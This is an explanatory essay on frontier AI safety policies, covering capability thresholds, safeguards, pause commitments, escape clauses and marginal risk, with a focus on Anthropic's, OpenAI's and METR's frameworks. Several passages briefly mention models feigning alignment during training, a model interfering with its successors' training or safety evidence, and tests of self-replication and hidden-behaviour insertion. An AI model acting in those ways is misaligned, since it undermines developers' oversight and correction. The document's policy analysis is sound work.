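# Capability Thresholds and Unilateral Pause Commitments in Frontier AI Safety Policy

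## What thresholds, safeguards and pause commitments are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, most leading frontier developers have published frontier safety policies. In its policy, a company names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, describes the safeguards it would want for a model that had them, and in many cases commits to stop work if those safeguards are not ready. The policies cover catastrophic harm, mainly from cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and help with biological weapons.

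The policies began as voluntary documents. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that develops tests for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic issued the first policy that September, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies that had made the Seoul commitments still had no policy, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

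### From training to release

To build a model, a developer first runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing. Staff test the model during training and again before release, and often use it inside the company to write code or run experiments. The company then releases the model to customers or, in some cases, publishes the weights for anyone to download.

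The company can therefore halt training, keep the model out of internal use, or withhold it from the public. METR gives two reasons for halting training. A company with weak security may be creating a model that thieves will take, and some faults, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' aims, may be detectable only during training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a danger of internal use, which is that a model an AI company relies on heavily could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety. Withholding a model from the public protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against the dangers of training or internal use. A company that promises only not to release a model can continue training it and using it internally indefinitely.

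In some policies, what a developer halts depends on which protection is inadequate. G42, an Emirati developer, commits to restricting release if its protections against misuse fall short, and to pausing further development if its security does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements by severity instead. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Internal use gets less attention. Although the framework covers some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, METR's comparison has headings for halting deployment and development but none for halting internal use.

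### Thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the company rewrote the policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A threshold becomes a tripwire when a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches it. Developers mostly test for tripwires indirectly, with tasks that are easier than the real-world ones.

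In these policies, the company decides whether its model has reached a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever it could not show that the model fell well short. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

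Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. They include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and limiting access. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. A developer needs both because, as Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, anyone with the weights may be able to undo the refusal training, so a model that reliably refuses to help users is still dangerous if stolen. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 safeguards should withstand persistent attempts at misuse and attempts by non-state groups to steal the weights.

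These protections require substantial staff time. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. METR's policy director Painter (2025) reported in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that the burden is heavier for small developers. Some reach the frontier with fewer than thirty people, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. A model could therefore reach a threshold before the safeguards exist.

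### What a pause commitment adds

A threshold marks when a model needs more safeguards, and a pause commitment states what the company will do if those safeguards are not in place. People often confuse the two, probably because the usual formula contains both. Karnofsky's primer defines an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and adds that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time. Without that addition, the company has thresholds and a list of safeguards it ought to build, but it has not said what it will do if they aren't ready in time.

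Two policies show the parts separately. Amazon names capability thresholds and promises not to release a model that crosses one without adequate safeguards, but METR found no promise to stop training such a model. NVIDIA writes of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", yet METR found no capability thresholds in its policy, so an outsider cannot tell when a pause would be necessary. METR's findings for all twelve companies, as of December 2025, come out like this:

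| Developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

A "yes" here means METR found a relevant passage, and some passages are weak. For example, METR counts OpenAI as having conditions for halting release, but under the text METR quotes, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

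Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described its pause in more detail than most. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not implement them immediately, it could first use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the gap was in security. Meanwhile, it would not train any model of equal or greater capability until it met the security standard, though it could resume training before meeting the deployment standard. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, so pausing was a last resort even while that promise was in force.

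### How pause commitments differ

All the halts that METR quotes are conditional. An unconditional pause would stop training on a given date or at a given model size, whatever the tests had found. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment when it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta sets a higher bar, stopping development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a potentially catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Under one of its halts, Magic, a small developer of coding models, would stop developing its models if they passed 50% on a public programming benchmark before it had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, and would not resume until the tests were ready.

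Pause commitments also differ in whether they depend on what rivals do. A unilateral pause commitment holds whatever competitors do. Few commitments are fully unilateral, because many developers want a way out if a careless rival overtakes them. Some use an escape clause, a stated condition under which the developer may stop following its commitment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The trade-press report *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a similar provision at OpenAI, which may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk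 system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind takes rivals into account less directly, since it may judge its security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capability.

A competitor-contingent commitment applies only in stated competitive situations. Anthropic adopted this form when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. This commitment holds until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a second commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

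The difference between the two forms matters most when a company knows little about its rivals, which is presumably most of the time. A developer with an escape clause is bound until it has grounds to invoke the clause, whereas a competitor-contingent commitment doesn't bind a developer until it has evidence that the commitment applies. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitment applies, and will have to use its judgement.

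Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish a new version before it took effect, but no outsider could veto it. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of those revisions were modest, and a young policy probably should change often. Still, a promise binds a company rather loosely if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, did not expect voluntary ones to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

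Law has begun to change this, but only in part. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The provisions that METR quotes require thresholds, mitigations, and a review before release or extensive internal use, but not a promise to stop. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring one. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, though each company defines its own risk tiers. Both leading American developers have also written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic (2026) points to a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

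Any developer can pause without having committed to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to halt development whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it. A commitment is useful to outsiders because it lets them predict when a developer will pause, and complain if it does not.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether a developer should consider its rivals depends on which risk it is trying to limit. Absolute risk is the risk that its own models pose with its safeguards in place, regardless of other developers. Marginal risk is the risk that its models add to what other developers' models already pose.

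Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a model that can coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. With only Alder's model on sale, the chance of a catastrophe over the next year would be 4%. With only Birch's, it would be 4.5%. Most would-be attackers could use either model equally well, so with both on sale the chance is only 5%. Alder's absolute risk is 4%. Its marginal risk is half a percentage point, because the chance would be 4.5% without its model.

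Suppose Alder has promised to keep its risk to 1% or less. If the promise concerns absolute risk, Alder must withdraw its model, which lowers the danger to the world only from 5% to 4.5%. If it concerns marginal risk, Alder can carry on, because its marginal risk is only 0.5 percentage points. By the same calculation, Birch's marginal risk is 5% minus 4%, or one percentage point. Both companies stay within the limit while the world faces a 5% chance of catastrophe, and 3.5 points of that appear in neither company's marginal figure. If both withdrew, this source of risk would disappear.

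Those numbers are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever one company's model can substitute for another's. This is why Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what others did. Under version 3.4, it still assesses absolute risk in its Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also set out its comparison with competitors.

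"Marginal" can also refer to the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, rather than beyond rivals' models. Painter noted that companies often ask whether a test shows any increase in danger over what a person could already do with a search engine. OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas a baseline made of rivals' models rises whenever a rival releases something more dangerous. A developer that measures itself against rivals can therefore pose increasing absolute risk without any increase in its marginal risk.

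In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, keeping capability thresholds but withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. It also turned its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Other developers face the same choice, since any of them could approach a threshold before its safeguards are ready and while a rival is still training. What is gained and lost when a developer still defines the point at which its models become dangerous but no longer promises to stop there on its own?

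## How a tripwire is designed: the first frameworks, 2023 and 2024

The people who designed the first safety policies meant thresholds and pauses to work together. Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning in detail in two 2024 papers. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, published that September, he worked through a single commitment about chemical and biological weapons. In December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve the same treatment. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

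### From a threat to a delay

The design starts from a threat. In Karnofsky's example, AI greatly increases the number of people who can make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the skill today. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites one estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and very few of them would want to hurt anyone. Expertise may be the main obstacle for some weapons, because the materials are fairly cheap and easy to get, though experts dispute this for biological weapons. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages and photographs, and a model that could coach as well would offer the same help to everyone with access to it.

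The next step is to name the capability that would make the threat real. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice so well that the novice has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He gave illustrative figures for the vaguer terms. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10%. He left "catastrophic" undefined but offered Covid-19 as a reference point, which cost an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. Without figures like these, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model had the capability.

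Nobody can test for this capability directly. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model, basic equipment and the internet, give a second group everything except the model, and tell both to make and release a weapon. A safer version would set them harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, for example with a pathogen that cannot spread between people, but this is still slow and expensive. In another approach, a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat. Researchers can see where novices get stuck and what advice helps them, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. One question might show the model a photograph of a novice's unfinished work and ask what has gone wrong. The cheapest tests, and the most common in 2024, ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

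A simple test is mainly useful when the model fails it. A model that cannot answer textbook questions about biology is very unlikely to be able to coach someone through making a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be a poor coach, so the developer needs a harder test to find out. Anthropic used simple tests in this way on Claude 3, released in 2024. According to the model's documentation, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, Anthropic set a low threshold so that reaching it would prompt discussion with experts and a closer look at the transcripts. Claude 3 did not reach it. In a trial, people using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate, and faster, than people using only internet search.

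Tests that are easy to run become less useful as models improve, because eventually every new model passes them. Karnofsky therefore proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the real thing. If a model passes, the developer has no practical way to show that it falls short of the tripwire, and should arguably act as if the model may have crossed it. A limit eval also helps people design easier tests, which can use any task a model would need to master before it could pass the limit eval.

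Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and then do much better when someone more skilled uses it. It may also do well only because it memorised similar problems during training. Developers can reduce the first error by having experienced researchers try to get the best performance out of the model, and the second by keeping the test questions off the public web. They can also leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that a model is approaching the threshold.

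The developer then attaches safeguards. Karnofsky proposed two for this tripwire. The developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. To test the first safeguard, a red team (people employed to attack the system) tries to extract the advice, and the safeguard is adequate only if they fail. Security is harder to test because a single weakness can defeat all the other protections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, which match levels of protection to types of attacker. Publishing the weights would break the security condition. Karnofsky saw a case for ruling out the open release of such a model, but did not settle the question because open models also have large benefits.

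Finally, in the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, a developer should not deploy a model with the capability, or even store one, until it can provide both safeguards. In practice, it probably has to stop training before the model reaches the tripwire, because a dangerous model could be stolen as soon as it exists. The design therefore depends on early warning that a model is approaching the tripwire.

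### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire

Karnofsky listed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- The safeguards might be hard to build. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can add it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without an elaborate commitment.
- The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
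- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon. For him this mostly meant things that some human experts can already do, and can do remotely.

The damage criterion accounts for society's reaction. A model that was very good at fraud might not meet it, because banks would respond to the early cases before the losses became large enough. Karnofsky compiled his list from conversations with company teams, government institutes and subject experts, along with rough estimates of damage. He called it a sketch and acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. The six capabilities are as follows.

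| Capability | Example of a demanding test | Karnofsky's view of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty | Plausibly trillions of dollars |
| Raising several mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts | Possibly well above a natural pandemic |
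| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the best intelligence services | Specialists attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part | Hard to estimate |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Researchers use the model to see if they find and exploit flaws much faster | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year |
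| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Randomised trials compare AI persuasion with conventional campaigning | Hard to quantify, but potentially serious |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | The model attempts the work of AI researchers, and the developer checks whether progress is accelerating | Speculative, but potentially extreme |

Karnofsky thought the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most damaging on record, cost an estimated $10 billion, which only just reaches his lower figure. Twenty months after he published the list, cyber was the area where OpenAI could not rule out its Critical level.

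AI research differs from the other capabilities in the table because its danger is mostly indirect. Karnofsky estimated that the top teams in frontier AI research had at most a few hundred people each. A model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, and every other capability could then arrive before anyone had prepared for it. Ideally, the safeguards would include security against the best-resourced spies and a reliable way to detect a model that was pursuing goals of its own. In 2024 no developer had either, and nobody knew how long they would take to develop, so a promise to pause at this threshold could mean a very long pause.

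### Why developers decide in advance

A company that has just finished a model may discover that the model can guide a novice through making a weapon. By then the company has spent the money, customers are waiting, and a rival may release something similar next month. Delay would certainly hurt the company, while the harm from release is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. If the company has waited until this point to decide how to respond, it will be tempted to release the model. If it had made and published that decision a year earlier, it would still be tempted, but outsiders could see if it gave in.

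Deciding early also gives the company time to build the safeguards. A developer that expects to reach a tripwire in two years can work out how many security engineers it must hire by then. In a passage that the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models. Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete on safeguards if they could not release powerful models without them.

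If-then commitments also spare developers the expense of strong security and constant monitoring for less capable models. These measures would achieve little for a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon, though the developer still has to test it.

A conditional commitment can also win support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year will expect the commitment to force strong safeguards by then, while someone who thinks they are decades away will expect it to require little more than some tests for now. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) similarly describes the policies as attractive both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to those who think it is too early to worry.

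METR acknowledged that this compromise depends on the tests. If they miss a dangerous capability, the people who were worried have agreed to a policy that does not protect them, while repeated false alarms place burdens on the sceptics that they never accepted. Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability entirely, so the approach may never be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and close. Deciding on the response in advance also does not settle whether a particular model has met the condition, and commercial pressure can influence that judgement too.

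### The safety margin in Anthropic's first policy

A model keeps improving between tests, so a developer can pass a tripwire without noticing. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, addressed this by requiring tests at regular intervals and setting them to trigger early. It measured both the interval between tests and the safety margin in effective compute.

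Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute is roughly how much calculation the same model would have needed without improvements in technique. If a new technique halves the calculation needed for the same performance, a training run of the same size counts as twice as much effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's measured performance, such as how well it predicts text held back for testing.

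Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months, since better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a large new training run. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point where a test would trigger and the point where the model would be dangerous.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 100 and finds nothing. The next test, at just under 400 units, triggers. The model is still about a third below the dangerous level, so there is some time to stop, but not much. Training used about 300 units between the two tests, and about 200 remain before the dangerous level. If training continues at a steady rate,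 Anthropic must finish its testing in about two-thirds of the time that passed between the two tests.

If the buffer is only threefold, the test triggers at 200 units. A model tested just below 200 does not trigger the test, and the next test comes at just under 800. By then the model has been dangerous since 600, without any warning. The buffer must therefore be at least as large as the interval between tests, and somewhat larger if the tests take time to run.

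A buffer smaller than the interval between tests can still give warning, because a test may fall between the trigger and the dangerous level. If tests are equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that such a buffer gives no warning is 1 − log(buffer) ÷ log(interval), or about 21% for a threefold buffer and a fourfold interval.

| Buffer | Test triggers at | First test to trigger, at worst | Model's position by then | Chance of no warning before 600 |
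|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 100 | Just under 400 | A third below the dangerous level | 0% |
| Fourfold | 150 | Just under 600 | Almost at the dangerous level | 0%, but no time to run the test |
| Threefold | 200 | Just under 800 | A third above the dangerous level | About 21% |
| Twofold | 300 | Just under 1,200 | Twice the dangerous level | 50% |

These calculations assume that a capability appears at a predictable point on the scale. Effective compute tracks general performance, but a particular skill, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure, could appear earlier than the general trend suggests. Anthropic also had no dangerous model to compare against, so it could only aim for a sixfold gap. It later removed the buffer from the policy.

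Anthropic's policy gives an example of an early trigger, a test of whether a model might be able to survive and copy itself without human help. It lists five placeholder tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, including writing a simple self-spreading program for undefended machines and inserting a hidden behaviour into an open model. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten attempts, on the reasoning that developers can usually turn occasional success into reliable success. Passing half the tasks, in practice three of the five, would trigger the response, although a model that could do this would still be well short of surviving on its own.

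### What Anthropic promised about pausing

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Scaling meant increasing a model's capabilities, through more compute or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, which the company says it was adopting unilaterally. A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarized the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. People later disputed whether it was really a promise.

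The policy also specified what would happen after a test triggered. If the security measures for the next level were in place, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would pause and investigate, and what it did next would depend on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, it would design a new one and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the next level's security measures were in place.
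- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. This matters because a company that would run out of money during a pause cannot credibly promise one.

Anthropic's policy gave it almost no room to relax its commitments because of what rivals did. The policy measured danger against what people could do without advanced AI, and a footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Anthropic explained that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom and that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable, which in effect rejected the marginal-risk argument in advance.

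Anthropic allowed one exception, for "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help defend against. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

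The amendment procedure was much less restrictive. As in version 2.2, the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided the company recorded the change first. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level, but it put no limit on how far an amendment could go, so the same procedure could adjust a test or remove the pause.

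### How the other early designs compared

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal a week after Anthropic's policy. The two had worked together, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in the policy for its advice. METR wanted every policy to have five parts: limits on the capabilities a developer could handle, protections, tests, a response if a model passed the limits, and accountability. The last part would let outsiders check whether the developer was keeping its commitments, and would prevent it from making rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

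METR was stricter about internal use than many later policies were. In its weapons example, a developer that could not stop its model from giving dangerous help would have to withhold the model from its own staff as well as from customers. METR also considered capabilities for which no adequate protection existed. If a model could potentially cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to models that could, a company might commit to pause indefinitely until safety research caught up.

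OpenAI took a different approach in its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which allowed it to deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would score each risk twice, before and after applying safeguards. Both limits applied to the second score, so OpenAI could deploy a model that was dangerous without safeguards if it judged that they had reduced the risk to medium. This comes closer to measuring risk than a pure capability threshold does, but it depends heavily on how well the company assesses its own safeguards. The limits were still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated them in an update for the Paris AI summit.

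OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, including after every doubling of effective compute, but it would halt development later. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model could reach "high" by giving someone with introductory training in a field such as biology enough help to create a weapon. OpenAI would then strengthen its security and could continue developing the model. Development would stop at "critical", which might require the model to help anyone at all create a weapon, or to carry out the whole process without human help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but thought the critical thresholds were too high, given that a mistake there could be irreversible. He also thought the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

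Google DeepMind's first framework was looser. It named critical capability levels but let the company choose the safeguards for each one case by case. If a model reached a warning level too early, the company would pause development or deployment or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies that had no policy yet. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the agreement, whose sixteen original signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. In the extreme case, each pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The passages on thresholds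 make no exception for what rivals do, so on paper the pause is unilateral.

However, each company would decide what was intolerable. It was supposed to seek input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, but no one else had to approve its decision. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the agreement with a threshold so high that its models would never reach it. The UK government reported that 27 countries also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, which would have limited this freedom.

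### Escape clauses and the path to regulation

Karnofsky recognised that a voluntary pause could backfire if careful companies stopped while careless ones went on. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause in case someone not following them was close to building a more capable model. In 2024 he hoped this was not imminent, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments.

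METR had proposed a more demanding version of the clause. Before using it, a developer would have to believe that the risk from other companies was unacceptably high, and would have to exhaust other ways of reducing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It could then continue while working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

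Karnofsky's short version of the clause requires only a fact about a competitor, and in a close race that condition could hold most of the time. METR's version requires the company to admit that its own models may be about to cause a catastrophe. Few executives would want to sign such a statement, so they would have a strong reason to look for another solution first. The admission would also give governments a clear reason to act.

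Karnofsky pointed out that weak security could create the kind of rival that escape clauses are written for. If someone steals a careful company's model weights, the thief can catch up without doing the research and may take no precautions with the model. He therefore considered it a major goal of the commitments to make security strong enough to resist even foreign intelligence services.

He regarded all of this as temporary. Companies would first publish voluntary commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Over the following years, standards bodies would turn the best practices into formal standards, and outside auditors would check compliance. Governments could then write regulations based on what had worked, perhaps as soon as about two years after the September 2024 paper. He thought regulators should ultimately hold AI developers to stricter rules than the companies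 would set for themselves. Legislators acted within roughly that time, though California's law and the EU's code still let the companies choose many of the thresholds themselves.

METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests quickly, and governments could later hire the people who had run them. Some readers worried that METR was offering voluntary policies as a substitute for law. In October 2023, METR revised its proposal to clarify that this was not its intent and that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A regulator can solve the problem of the careless rival by applying the same threshold to every company.

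### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Simeon Campos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, was among those who objected in 2023 that the new policies left out a basic step of risk management. In many safety-critical industries, engineers first decide how much risk is tolerable and then work out what the system needs to stay below that level. The first AI policies started with capabilities instead, and no company stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept.

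Capability is an imperfect measure of risk. Two equally capable models would cross the same threshold, but one that anyone could download for free would be far more dangerous than one available only to a few vetted laboratories. Karnofsky noted that the risk also depends partly on conditions outside AI, such as how tightly suppliers control the sale of synthetic DNA. The early policies allowed for this to some extent. OpenAI scored its models after applying safeguards, and Anthropic could move a model to a lower safety level if society's defences improved.

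*Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank IAPS, made a related criticism. It compared Anthropic's policy with guidance the British government had issued in October 2023. It called the policy a commendable first step, but found room for improvement on several important practices in the guidance.

Defenders of the policies replied that any estimate of the risk would have been too uncertain to use. In version 1.0, Anthropic acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem, including how large the current risk was. To estimate the expected deaths from AI-assisted weapons, for example, a company might multiply the number of people who would attempt an attack, the chance that each would succeed and the number each success would kill. If each of these could be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either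 direction. A limit based on it would constrain very little, because a company could defend almost any decision by choosing favourable assumptions.

Karnofsky also argued that companies should not wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before committing to safeguards, since they were not waiting for one before building more powerful models. This is a good reason to begin with capability thresholds, which a company can test for today.

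The case for leaving tolerable risk unstated is weaker. Karnofsky suggested rough figures, such as a 10% chance of success for a novice attacker and damage of $100 billion, and outsiders can dispute a rough figure more easily than a vague phrase. Any company that sets a threshold must also judge how much risk it will accept, whether or not it publishes the number. The omission matters most when the safeguards are nearly good enough. If a red team gets past them once in a thousand attempts, the company cannot use a capability threshold to decide whether to release the model or wait.

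## What happened as models approached the thresholds, late 2024 to early 2026

Anthropic kept its first policy for about a year, then rewrote most of the testing rules. It issued three revisions between October 2024 and May 2025. Eight days after the last one took effect, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI made two similar decisions in the following nine months, one about biology and one about hacking. In all three cases, the company had not established that its model had crossed the threshold.

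### Version 2.0: from fixed tests to an overall case

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic chose particular tests beforehand, and a model that passed them triggered a response. In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, the company instead had to make an overall case that each notably more capable model was far enough below every threshold. The case has four parts:

- Anthropic lists the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse the model, and argues that it has left out nothing important.
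- It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
- It shows that its own researchers, with the resources a realistic attacker would have, cannot get enough useful help from the model. They test a version without refusal training.
- It forecasts whether more training or better tools would change the results before the next round of tests.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

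Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety buffer at the same time, because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, unless effective compute rose fourfold sooner, because it found that the shorter interval had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. These reasons are reasonable, but the changes reduced the safety margin in the written policy. A model that tested just below a threshold could grow almost fourfold in effective compute before the next full assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer could set a lower limit in that case but was not required to.

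Anthropic turned its test of whether a model might survive and copy itself into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, aiming to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place. The company said it had set the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that capabilities at that level did not require ASL-3. It added a threshold for AI research instead.

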